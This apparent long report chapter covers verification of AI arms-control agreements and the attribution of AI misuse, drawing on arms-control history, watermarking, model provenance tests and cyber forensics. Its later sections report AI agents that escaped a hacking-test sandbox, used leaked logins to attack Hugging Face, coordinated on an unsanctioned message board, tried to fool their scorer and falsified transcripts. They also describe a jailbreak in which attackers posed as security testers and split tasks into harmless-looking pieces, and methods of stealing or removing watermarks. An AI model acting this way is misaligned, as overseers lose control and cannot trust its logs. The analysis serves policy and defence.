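Scher and colleagues argue that the arrangement reflects where power lies, and that no agreement would work without both the United States and China. They are probably right that neither would accept a court it could not control. The veto matters less at declared sites, where American and Chinese inspectors would already be present, than at hidden sites, where a government planning a breach would put its chips.

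A veto would not end such a dispute. If China refused an inspection, the United States would still have its own intelligence, and Article XII would still let it act. The refusal would probably increase American suspicions, although an innocent government might refuse to protect a military secret. So when one of the two leading AI powers is the suspect, the draft leaves the decision to the other power alone, which may have to choose between accepting the risk and sabotaging a site that nobody has inspected. This gives China a reason to let inspectors in if it has nothing forbidden to hide, but it would have to trust the Americans not to use the visit to identify targets.

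The simplest fix would be to follow the Chemical Weapons Convention and deny a vote to both the accuser and the accused. On a two-member council, neither country could then block an inspection, and each could inspect the other up to 20 times a year. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted similar annual quotas for declared missile sites. Undeclared sites are more sensitive, so the two council members might insist on a lower quota, advance approval of inspector lists, and the right to cover unrelated equipment.

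Another fix would separate fact-finding from the verdict, as the OPCW does. The technical body could investigate and publish its findings without the Council's approval, while the Council kept its power over penalties. China and the United States could still block sanctions against themselves, but they could not prevent other governments from reading the evidence. In Syria, attribution continued despite Russia's veto because the OPCW's members could move it to a conference where no state had a veto. The draft on the book's website would create a similar conference, with one vote for each party. Scher and colleagues' version has none, so if either founding member stopped an investigation, the other parties would have no other body to take it to.

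## The objection that unproved breaches go unanswered, and the record of past treaties

Denying a suspected party its vote, or letting the technical body publish its findings, would make a case harder to suppress. Sceptics of arms control reply that these measures would change little. They argue that a breach goes unpunished if nobody can prove who committed it, and that violators often escape punishment even when everyone knows who they are.

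### Iklé's question

The American strategist Fred Iklé made the best-known version of this argument in *After Detection – What?* (1961), which he wrote while American, British and Soviet diplomats were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. Most of the debate was about how to detect a secret test. Iklé thought a government considering one would also ask what its rivals would do when they found out. He had made the same point in a RAND memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), arguing that the risk of detection won't deter a government that expects to gain from a violation even if it is caught.

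*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* (Roberts 2001) gives several reasons why a violator might expect its breach to go unanswered. The public in the injured country has to find the evidence authoritative and impartial, so any doubt helps the violator. The injured government may have larger plans that depend on the violator's goodwill, and may not want to risk them over a breach that has already happened. Doves in that country will resist military measures. Any indignation abroad will soon fade.

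Even a strong reaction may not be enough. If the injured state only rebuilds the weapons it had given up, the violator is no worse off than before the treaty, and it would have gained if nobody had caught it. Iklé summed up the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". He concluded that the reaction had to leave the violator worse off, so the injured state had to accept higher military spending and a more dangerous arms race. Likewise, if the only penalty for a forbidden AI training run were that everyone else could now do one, the violator would still have its model and a head start.

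Roberts found that governments had acquired many more tools since 1961, including inspectorates, standing commissions and sanctions against individual companies. But he found few cases in which they had brought a violator back into compliance without a change of regime. States also tended to lose interest in breaches that did not threaten them. Middle Eastern governments did little about North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian governments did little about Iraq's.

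The United States and the Soviet Union sometimes chose not to accuse each other of possible breaches. The test ban they signed in 1963 allowed underground explosions only if no radioactive debris left the country. Some tests leaked gas and particles that drifted across borders, so each side had evidence of possible breaches and knew where they came from. But each also had its own leaks to worry about, and according to the National Security Archive (2013), a "gentlemen's agreement" spared both from public criticism.

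Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, apply the sceptical argument to AI. They expect China to sign an agreement and cheat, while American courts make American companies obey it. They point out that between the world wars, the other powers knew Germany was breaking the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to stop it. They also think inspection is hopeless, because the same model can write both a legal brief and a phishing campaign. They would have the United States use export controls to keep advanced chips from its rivals. But their article describes at least 11 Chinese organisations that sought access to restricted chips through cloud services, and an alleged scheme to divert servers through Singapore. Enforcing export controls also requires finding out who is using which chips, so their alternative doesn't avoid the problem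 of attribution.

### Three inspections or seven

The negotiators of the test ban never reached Iklé's question, because they could not agree on how to detect a breach. Seismometers could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Burr and Montford (2003) report in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* that American officials in the early 1960s usually spoke of 20 inspections a year, a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. They later treated eight to ten as enough to deter cheating, and President Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered two or three.

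Khrushchev thought he was accepting an American offer, because he had heard that Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, had mentioned two to four inspections to a Soviet deputy foreign minister. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten. The two had talked informally and without an interpreter, according to *Summary of Print Volume VII* by the State Department's Office of the Historian. On 1 April 1963, the United States and Britain formally proposed seven inspections and seven automatic seismic stations, according to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's history of the talks. Khrushchev withdrew his offer in July.

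The difference between three and seven inspections mattered. If 20 inspections covered a fifth of the unidentified tremors, there were about 100 of them a year. If the Soviet Union had hidden ten explosions among them and inspectors had picked sites at random, three inspections would have had a 27 per cent chance of finding at least one, and seven would have had a 53 per cent chance. For a single hidden explosion, the chances would have been 3 and 7 per cent. Inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but no calculation could show how high a chance was high enough. The Office of the Historian's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* shows that the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, rejected the idea that science could determine the number of inspections.

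Both governments had other motives. American officials hoped that inspections would open up Soviet society. Khrushchev called the scientists who favoured inspections a cover for spies, and later wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. In Washington, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep testing, and critics of a ban developed elaborate theories of how the Soviet Union could evade it. New American data seemed to show that explosions were harder to identify than scientists had thought, which hardened positions before the data turned out to be wrong. The treaty of August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and the superpowers went on testing underground.

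### When monitoring reveals too much

Khrushchev's fear is an example of a more general problem. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that a state needs to see enough of its rival's activities to detect cheating, but whatever it sees may also help it win a war. They analyse this with a mathematical model in which one state may secretly arm and another may monitor it. Leaving out some detail, the first state will comply if:

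chance of exposure × reward for complying ≥ expected gain from cheating

Suppose, using invented figures, that the reward for complying is worth 10 units and the expected gain from cheating is worth 4. If satellites and spies would expose cheating 28 per cent of the time, the expected loss from cheating is only 2.8 units, so the state cheats. Inspectors raise the chance of exposure to 55 per cent and the expected loss to 5.5, so the state complies. But suppose the inspectors also learn things that would be worth 4 units to the monitoring state in a conflict. The monitoring state must then receive at least 4 more units from the agreement, or it will break off and use what it has learned. That leaves only 6 units to reward compliance, which lowers the expected loss from cheating to 3.3, so there is no agreement both states would keep.

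Iraq in the 1990s is Coe and Vaynman's clearest example. To confirm that Saddam Hussein had no banned weapons, inspectors needed access to his palaces and to the office that had hidden his earlier weapons programmes. The same office organised his bodyguards, and the CIA was using inspections to help people who wanted to overthrow him. He obstructed visits to these places, and American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he had weapons. By the 2003 invasion, he had no stockpiles left. A rule that treats refusal to cooperate as evidence of guilt can therefore mislead an accuser badly.

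Daley (2026) thinks in *Proving the Negative* that AI would make the problem worse. He imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and let monitors check them. He borrows a comparison from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Satellites can count missile silos, but a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector who examines it may learn trade secrets that have nothing to do with weapons. AI data centres resemble both. They are big industrial sites, but the same chips may do commercial work in the morning and intelligence analysis at night. A monitor who checks how the chips are connected and how busy they are could also learn how quickly the country could mobilise them for war.

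In Daley's account, these difficulties make one another worse. A state that fears spying limits what monitors can see. The monitors are then less certain that it is complying, and domestic opponents of the agreement use this uncertainty to demand more proof. More proof requires more intrusive monitoring, which makes the inspected state more afraid of spying. AI speeds this up, because better software can find a hidden training run and can also work out a laboratory's schedule from harmless-looking records. A state also has to consider what its rival might learn from stored data using software available in five years. So a better monitoring system might make an agreement less likely.

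Opponents of a test ban could always describe another way to cheat, such as setting off a bomb in a huge underground cavity to weaken the tremor. The method was real, but opponents assumed the most favourable rock and the easiest construction, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity unnoticed. Daley expects a similar dispute over a compute limit, with one side treating every conceivable evasion as proof that nobody can verify the agreement.

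He doesn't rule out agreements, but he wants monitoring equipment that reports only whether the rules were kept and lets the inspected state check what it recorded. The 1987 treaty that abolished the superpowers' intermediate-range missiles offers a precedent. The United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them at its own factories. Under the compromise that Coe and Vaynman describe, inspectors watched one missile factory, using a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type but revealed nothing else about the missile. Daley calls it conjecture whether anyone could do the same for AI chips against a hostile state.

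The trade-off disappears when a state can see enough from outside. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, points out that observing a rival without its consent creates no new risk for the rival, since the observer would be watching with or without an agreement. Because air crosses borders, scientists can sample it without a state's consent, and they found the violators this way in the best-documented of the following cases.

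### The gas that should have been disappearing

CFC-11, a chemical once used to make insulating foam, destroys ozone. The Montreal Protocol required countries to stop producing it by 2010. Old foam and refrigerators still leak it, but the leak should shrink every year. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that its concentration in the atmosphere fell by about 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.0 a year from 2015 to 2017.

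Researchers narrowed down the source without visiting a factory. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by half, which pointed to a source in the north. At an observatory on Mauna Loa in Hawaii, air with unusually high levels of CFC-11 also began to contain more of two other industrial gases that eastern Asia emits in large amounts. The researchers used wind models to trace that air back to eastern Asia.

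Montzka and colleagues estimated that annual global emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 13,000 tonnes (give or take 5,000), from 54,000 to 67,000. They found that changes in air circulation might account for up to half of the apparent rise, but simulations without extra emissions could not reproduce the measurements. Old foam could be the source only if it was leaking twice as fast as 15 years earlier, which seemed improbable. They concluded that somebody was probably making new CFC-11 and not reporting it.

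The paper came out in May 2018. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted Chinese foam manufacturers, and within weeks 18 companies in ten provinces had admitted to using the gas, which was cheap and worked well. These admissions did not show how much of the global increase came from China.

Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) answered that question a year later in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*. They used stations at Gosan in South Korea and on the Japanese island of Hateruma, where CFC-11 levels jumped whenever polluted air passed over, and the jumps grew after 2012. Readings at stations outside Asia were consistent with falling emissions, Matthew Rigby told Science News in *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. The team combined the measurements with weather data to work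 out where the gas had come from. Eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes more per year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, according to Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*.

This accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise, or perhaps more, as the Environmental Investigation Agency noted in *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*. Nobody could say with confidence where the rest came from, partly because large areas of the world had no suitable monitoring station nearby. The measurements also did not show which factories had made most of the gas.

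The other parties to the Montreal Protocol asked their scientific panels for more information and imposed no penalty. Chinese authorities found and closed some illegal factories. In 2019, global emissions fell to about 52,000 tonnes, 18,000 fewer than the year before, and emissions from eastern China dropped below their level before the increase. The breach had lasted about six years. It ended within two years of the first paper, without anyone having to show that the Chinese government knew about the factories. The factories were breaking Chinese law as well as the treaty, so the government could close them without admitting that it had done anything wrong.

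### A flash over the southern ocean

On 22 September 1979, the American satellite Vela 6911 recorded a double flash over the South Atlantic or the southern Indian Ocean. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere produces a very short flash and then a longer one. Vela satellites had recorded 41 such signals before, all from confirmed nuclear tests. Suspicion fell on Israel and South Africa, separately or together. Both had joined the 1963 treaty, which forbids tests in the atmosphere, and neither has admitted to a test.

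American aircraft collected air samples and found no radioactive debris. A White House panel under Jack Ruina, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported in 1980 that the signal was probably not an explosion. The satellite's two light sensors had disagreed in a way they had not in earlier tests, and the panel suggested that a tiny meteoroid had hit the ageing satellite and thrown up fragments that reflected sunlight. The US Naval Research Laboratory and analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency disagreed with the panel. The laboratory thought that sounds picked up by underwater microphones came from an explosion.

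President Carter privately doubted the innocent explanation. In February 1980, he wrote in his diary that his scientists increasingly believed Israel had tested a bomb. But he had just brokered peace between Israel and Egypt and was running for re-election, and under a 1977 American law, countries that set off nuclear devices could lose aid. His government accused nobody and imposed no sanctions. It is hard to know whether he would have acted on better evidence, since the uncertainty was convenient for him. Iklé had predicted much the same behaviour 18 years earlier.

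Evidence was still emerging in 2018, when Lars-Erik De Geer and Christopher Wright argued that radioactive iodine measured in the thyroids of Australian sheep in late 1979 was consistent with a nuclear test on the day of the flash. Many specialists now think the flash came from a nuclear test, probably by Israel. But it lasted less than a second, so nobody could measure it again, and much of the American evidence is still secret.

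### Anthrax and yellow rain

An anthrax outbreak that began in April 1979 killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals. American officials suspected that spores had escaped from a military laboratory in the city, which would have been evidence of a secret weapons programme. The Soviet Union had promised not to make biological weapons when it joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975.

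The United States raised its suspicions with Moscow in March 1980 but did not ask the UN Security Council to investigate, as the convention allows. A Soviet veto was likely, and the convention had no inspectors of its own. This is not unusual, since nearly 40 per cent of arms control agreements have no oversight at all, according to Uppsala University (2026). Soviet security officers confiscated the hospital records, and in 1988 Soviet doctors toured the United States to present the meat story. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised the American government, found it plausible. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union built a much larger anthrax plant in Kazakhstan.

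The truth came out only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. In May 1992, the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, said that the military had caused the outbreak. Meselson took a team to the city that year. Two local pathologists had hidden tissue samples from the victims, and these showed that people had inhaled the spores rather than eaten them. The team interviewed families and mapped where each victim had been in the daytime. Most had been in a narrow strip that ran south from the laboratory, and farm animals had died further along the same line. The wind had blown in that direction on Monday 2 April. Meselson and his colleagues published the map in 1994, but anyone with access to the city could have drawn it in 1979, the year of the outbreak.

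The United States had been right about Sverdlovsk, but by then it had damaged its credibility with another accusation. In September 1981, Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced that the Soviet Union and its allies were using fungal toxins as weapons in Southeast Asia. Refugees from Laos had described a yellow rain that made people ill, and an American laboratory had found toxins on a leaf and stem from Cambodia. Other laboratories, including the British government's, found pollen in similar samples but no toxins. Meselson and the bee expert Thomas Seeley concluded that the yellow spots were the droppings of wild honeybees, and watched swarms in Thailand produce a shower of them.

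The American government never withdrew the charge, and some people still believe that the refugees were victims of some kind of chemical attack. Roberts thinks the affair convinced many American allies that Washington could not keep its evidence straight. He adds that arguing about evidence was also convenient for the allies, because it spared them from having to punish anyone. Yellow rain counts against the claim that unproved breaches go unanswered, because Haig answered one publicly and with confidence. His accusation made later American accusations harder to believe.

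### What an AI breach would leave to measure

The foam factories went on releasing gas for years, so scientists could take more measurements and test their explanations. The stations belonged to several countries, and none needed China's permission. China was also willing to act. The Vela flash was brief, outsiders could not examine all the evidence, and the American government had reasons not to press the matter. At Sverdlovsk, physical evidence was plentiful, but the suspected state controlled it for 13 years. These comparisons rest on only a few cases and are suggestive at best, and breaches that nobody noticed are missing from the record.

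AI breaches would differ a good deal from one another in these respects.

| Breach | Lasting evidence | Who could measure it without the host state's help | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large forbidden training run | Heat and power use, for days or months | Other states, though they could see only that the site was busy | The host state or cloud provider |
| Hidden stock of chips | The chips, and heat whenever they run | Other states, if the site is large | The host state |
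| Forbidden capability in an open-weight model | The model itself | Anyone who can download and test it | Nobody, once copies have spread |
| Forbidden capability in a secret model | The model and the developer's records | Nobody, except through spies or witnesses | The developer or its home state |

A training run gives off heat steadily, as the foam factories gave off CFC-11, but the heat is much weaker evidence of a breach. After 2010, there was almost no legitimate reason to make CFC-11, so an unexplained increase in emissions pointed to a breach. A hot data centre may be doing permitted work, and the verifier needs access to the site to find out, which again raises the trade-off between detection and disclosure.

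Investigators also have less time to catch a forbidden training run, which may take only weeks. Scientists needed about five years of measurements before they published the rise in CFC-11, but the delay did limited harm because the ozone layer changes slowly. Daley writes that a system that finds a forbidden run after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". But a developer that breaks the limit once will probably want to train a better model later. If it keeps using the same chips, investigators get several chances to find them, as they did with the factories.

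States can set up independent measurements before they need them. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing a system for detecting nuclear explosions. It became the basis of the monitoring network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which detects explosions underground, in the oceans and in the air, and samples the air for radioactive particles. The treaty has not entered into force, but the network operates and member states receive its data. Another flash like that of 1979 would be much harder to dismiss today. Daley recommends similar joint tests for AI, but in short cycles because 20 years would be too long to wait. An open-weight model needs less preparation, since rival laboratories can test the same file and compare results. Critics of the American government's yellow rain claims could do this only in part.

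Whether anyone would act on a breach may depend mostly on who ordered it. If a company trained a forbidden model against its government's wishes, the government could shut it down and take credit, as China could with the foam makers. That is easier if other states present their evidence as a request for help rather than an accusation. If the government itself ordered the training run, it would have strong reason to deny the breach, as the Soviet Union did over Sverdlovsk. Historians might eventually learn the truth from its archives, but by then the model would be long out of date.

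## How far AI misuse can be traced to a user, a developer or a state

Investigators of a forbidden training run can look for a building full of chips, but after an attack carried out with AI, they have to start from the victim's computers. The model the attacker used may have run anywhere. Investigators depend on AI companies' records, marks in a model's output, and the traces that any hacker leaves, but few of these lead as far as a state.

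| Evidence | What it can identify | Who usually holds it | How a violator avoids it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider logs and customer checks | An account, and sometimes the person or company behind it | The AI company | False identities, resellers, open-weight models |
| Watermarks in outputs | The model that wrote a text | Whoever has the detection key | Rewriting the text |
| Fingerprints and tests of descent | The developer of the original model | That developer, or anyone if the model is public | Keeping the model secret |
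| Agent identifiers | Whoever deployed the agent | The websites it visited and the issuer of the identifier | Stolen logins |
| Cyber forensics | A group, sometimes a state | The victim, security companies, intelligence agencies | Shared tools and hijacked networks |

### What a provider's logs can show

When a person uses a model through its developer's website or programming interface, every request goes to computers that the developer controls or rents, so the developer can record the account, time, network address, payment method, request and reply. Customer checks, such as asking for a passport or a company's registration papers, connect the account to a name. These records are powerful evidence against a careless user because they include the exact wording of the user's requests.

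Careful users buy access through resellers. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, does not sell access to Claude in China. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes networks of fake accounts used to resell access to customers the company has excluded. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed its clients' requests together. Whenever Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it. The logs of such an account lead investigators to the reseller, but to identify the client they also need the reseller's records or a mistake by the client.

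A single account may not look suspicious. In June 2026, Anthropic told two US senators that operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba had held more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 false accounts, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. The campaign lasted 45 days, so the average account had about 26 exchanges a day, no more than a busy programmer might have. Providers therefore look for groups of accounts that send similar requests, share payment cards or show coordinated activity. These patterns show that the accounts are connected, but to identify who controls them, the provider has to match something in the logs with outside information.

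### Models on private chips

These logs exist only because the user's requests pass through somebody else's computers. A person who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own chips opens no account with the developer and sends it no requests.

Hugging Face ran an open-weight model on its own machines while investigating the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents. Its staff had first asked commercial models to analyse the attack, but the providers' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.AI. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says this had the benefit of keeping all the data on the company's systems. An attacker who ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines would have had the same privacy.

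Records of downloads and chip rentals may help trace misuse to a user. The site that hosts a model may record each download, but a popular model is downloaded many times, and anyone can pass on a copy. A cloud provider has a record if the user rents its chips, but not if the user owns them.

A register of chips would not fill the gap, because using a model takes far less compute than training one. The MIRI draft leaves groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. One reader commented under Hugging Face's disclosure that four small desktop machines were enough to run GLM-5.2 for forensic work of this kind. If that is right, an attacker could stay well below the draft's limit.

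### Watermarks

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer builds into a model's output. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues described a well-known method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before the model picks each token, a secret key and the previous token divide the vocabulary into a green part and a red part, and the software nudges the model towards green. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green each time, and G of a text's T tokens are green, the score is:

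z = (G − T/2) ÷ √(T/4)

In 200 tokens written by a person, about 100 should be green, give or take 7. If 140 are green, z is 5.7, which would happen by chance in roughly one in 130 million human-written texts. A detector with a threshold of z = 4 would wrongly flag about one human-written text in 30,000.

Those are theoretical rates for text that nobody has altered. In a follow-up, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), the same researchers had people thoroughly rewrite watermarked text. A detector set to give one false alarm in 100,000 then needed 800 tokens on average to find the watermark. A propaganda article might be that long, but a fraudulent email or a command typed into a victim's computer usually isn't. Code is also hard to watermark because often only one next token is correct, so the software can't steer the model toward another.

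A watermark can also point to the wrong company. Nikola Jovanović and colleagues reported in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024) that an attacker could learn to imitate or remove leading watermarks for less than $50, with an average success rate above 80 per cent. Someone could therefore add the watermark of a rival's model to their own text to shift the blame. Even a genuine watermark identifies only the model, so the developer would still have to search its logs for the user. The developer of an open-weight model would have no logs to search, and the user could probably switch the watermark off.

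### Tests of where a model came from

Sometimes the model itself is the evidence. If a model with a forbidden capability appeared online under an invented name, investigators would want to know whether somebody had trained it from scratch or altered an existing one.

A developer can make copies of its model easier to identify by adding a fingerprint, which is an odd reply that the model is trained to give to a secret question. If someone else's model gives the same reply, it is probably a copy, although further training may remove the fingerprint. Investigators can also compare the parameters of two models. Training starts from random numbers, so the parameters of separately trained models should not match closely. Sally Zhu and colleagues tested this approach in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) on all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models, and correctly identified every related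 pair.

The task is harder when investigators can only ask the suspect model questions. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), Ivica Nikolić, Teodora Baluta and Prateek Saxena compared the answers of more than 600 models. Their method identified 80 to 90 per cent of the models derived from another, and 90 to 95 per cent of the matches it reported were correct. The largest model they tested had 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the 2.8 trillion in Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July 2026.

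A larger share of the method's positive results would also be false if copies were rare. Suppose a test catches 85 per cent of copies and wrongly flags 2 per cent of other models. If 10 models out of 1,000 are copies, it will flag eight or nine of them and about 20 models that are not copies. These figures are invented, but they show why investigators should look for further evidence after a positive result. A correct result identifies the original developer, who may be the victim of a theft, but not who altered or used the model.

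### Identifiers for agents

An agent identifier links an AI agent to whoever deployed it, as a number plate links a vehicle to its registered owner. The deployer registers the agent and receives a digital key, the agent signs its requests with the key, and the websites it visits keep the signatures. A website that suffered damage could then find the deployer without knowing which model the agent used or where it ran. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposed identifiers for individual copies of AI systems.

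Agent identifiers work for deployers who want their agents to be identifiable, or who make mistakes. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used logins that other people had left exposed on the internet. One agent found 14 in a single public dataset and shared them with the other agents, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Websites could turn away agents without an identifier, but an agent with a person's login could pass for that person.

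OpenAI also had weak identification inside its own test environment. Many agents shared one login to the service from which they downloaded software, so OpenAI could not tell from the login alone which agent had taken an action. OpenAI began to remove the shared login on 5 July, after agents had taken control of the service.

### Conventional cyber forensics

A victim's computers may contain the attacker's tools, the addresses the attack came from, and links to outside accounts. Analysts compare these with earlier attacks and may conclude that the same group was responsible. To name a state, they usually also need evidence such as intercepted messages, informants, or a choice of targets that only one government would make.

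Governments can sometimes trace hacking to a state. In August 2025, CISA, the American cyber defence agency, joined the FBI, the NSA and foreign partners in attributing a worldwide espionage campaign to hackers sponsored by the Chinese state. But network addresses are becoming less useful for identifying hackers. The Washington Times (2026) reported an official warning that most hackers linked to China now work through networks of hijacked devices, and that several groups share the same networks. Tracing an address to one of these networks therefore doesn't show which group used it.

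Some suppliers specialise in helping hackers hide their location. The FBI, NSA and Cyber National Mission Force's *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (August 2026) describes one such group. It had supported the Chinese government since at least 2018, according to the US Justice Department, as cited in Lawfare's comparison of three such networks. American authorities disrupted another such network, Raptor Train, more than four years after it began.

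AI may remove further clues to an attacker's identity. Analysts have often recognised a group by malicious software that only it used. In the 2025 campaign that Anthropic discovered, the attackers relied mostly on free security tools, which anyone can download, and used Claude to operate them.

### The campaign that used Claude

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the company noticed the operation in mid-September 2025. The attackers had told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and had divided the work into small tasks that each looked harmless. They targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. In the ten days after it noticed the operation, Anthropic closed the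 accounts it found, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

Anthropic said with "high confidence" that a group it named GTG-1002 was sponsored by the Chinese state, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). A name like GTG-1002 is only a label for activity that analysts think belongs together. Anthropic used more than 30 such labels in its misuse report of September 2026.

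The 13-page report on GTG-1002 gives some support for the claim that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The accounts sent thousands of requests, at times several a second, which no person could have typed. But the report has no comparable evidence of China's involvement. It includes no network addresses, account details or code samples, and no explanation of why Anthropic thinks a state was behind the group. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, was among those who criticised the report for lacking technical details that other defenders could check. When Mandiant accused a Chinese military unit in 2013, it published more than 3,000 such details.

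Anthropic may have had good reasons for leaving them out. Details of how it caught the group would help the next one avoid detection, and victims may have asked for secrecy. Still, Anthropic acknowledges in the report that it could see only what happened on Claude. Its logs could show what the attackers wanted and perhaps where they connected from, but the logs probably didn't contain a government's orders. Anthropic probably linked the attackers to the state through their choice of targets, their network addresses or information from others, and outsiders can't judge the link without knowing which.

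Anthropic also had an interest in how readers understood the case. It ended its report by arguing that the abilities that made Claude useful to the attackers also make it crucial for defence. This interest does not make the attribution wrong. The company also had to admit that attackers had fooled its model, and it had little reason to invent that.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

When Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July 2026, it did not know who was behind it. Its staff had used AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, and within hours they had reconstructed what the intruder did and which logins it took. They could tell from the speed and number of actions that a system of AI agents had carried out the attack, but they did not know which model the agents used or whether it was commercial or open-weight. The company had already reported the attack to law enforcement.

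OpenAI's investigators identified the agents as the company's four days later. The agents had been taking a test of hacking skills when they got out of their isolated environment. They had run their first commands on Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe.

On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems, but nobody yet connected it with Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face logins among files in an outside storage account that the agents had used. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those logins after the attack. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the storage account and the network name of an OpenAI server. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible, five days after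 Hugging Face's disclosure (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

This was fast for a cyber attribution, and the evidence was strong because two companies had found the same clues independently. But it depended partly on luck, because the alert of 19 July came from an attack by agents on OpenAI's own computers, which had played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. Without that alert, OpenAI might not have looked when it did. Hugging Face had the server's name, but a human attacker would have tried not to leave one. OpenAI had also missed earlier signs. On 27 June, its staff traced suspicious activity to agents in the same hacking test and decided they did not need to stop it.

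OpenAI then let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigate at the company for six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had used a message board that OpenAI never intended them to have, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack.

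Wijk and colleagues' work did not change the conclusion about who was responsible, but it added evidence about why the agents acted as they did. In July, OpenAI had described models trying to get the test's solutions from Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. They based this on the agents' written reasoning, which is evidence of intent that investigators of human hackers rarely have. If agents from one country ever attack another country's government, such transcripts might help show that nobody ordered the attack, provided that government believes they are genuine.

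Tracing AI misuse to a user, a developer or a state could be difficult. In the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, AI agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify them. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained false entries, all on a small scale. Logs are therefore less reliable when a capable agent under investigation can interfere with them.

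OpenAI also controlled the investigation. It supplied the data and could remove any non-public information from the published report, although Wijk and colleagues state that they disclosed any important removals. Their remit did not include checking OpenAI's own account of the incident. They took no payment, but they used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000, and they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. They also admit they knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. A commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the American agency that investigates air crashes.

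No government seems to have suspected a state of ordering the attack, so investigators never had to establish whether one had, which is the hardest step. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

### Copying models by query

Accusers in the dispute over distillation often treat two questions as one. They have to show who sent the queries, and then that a developer used the answers to train a particular model.

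Provider logs bear mostly on the first question. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 false accounts. It said it had used network addresses, data attached to the requests, links between accounts and, in some cases, reports from other companies. The accusations rested on somewhat different evidence:

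| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What tied them to the developer, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Request data led to particular researchers; accounts shared payment methods and worked in step |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Request data matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Request data and infrastructure; the timing also fitted its public product plans |

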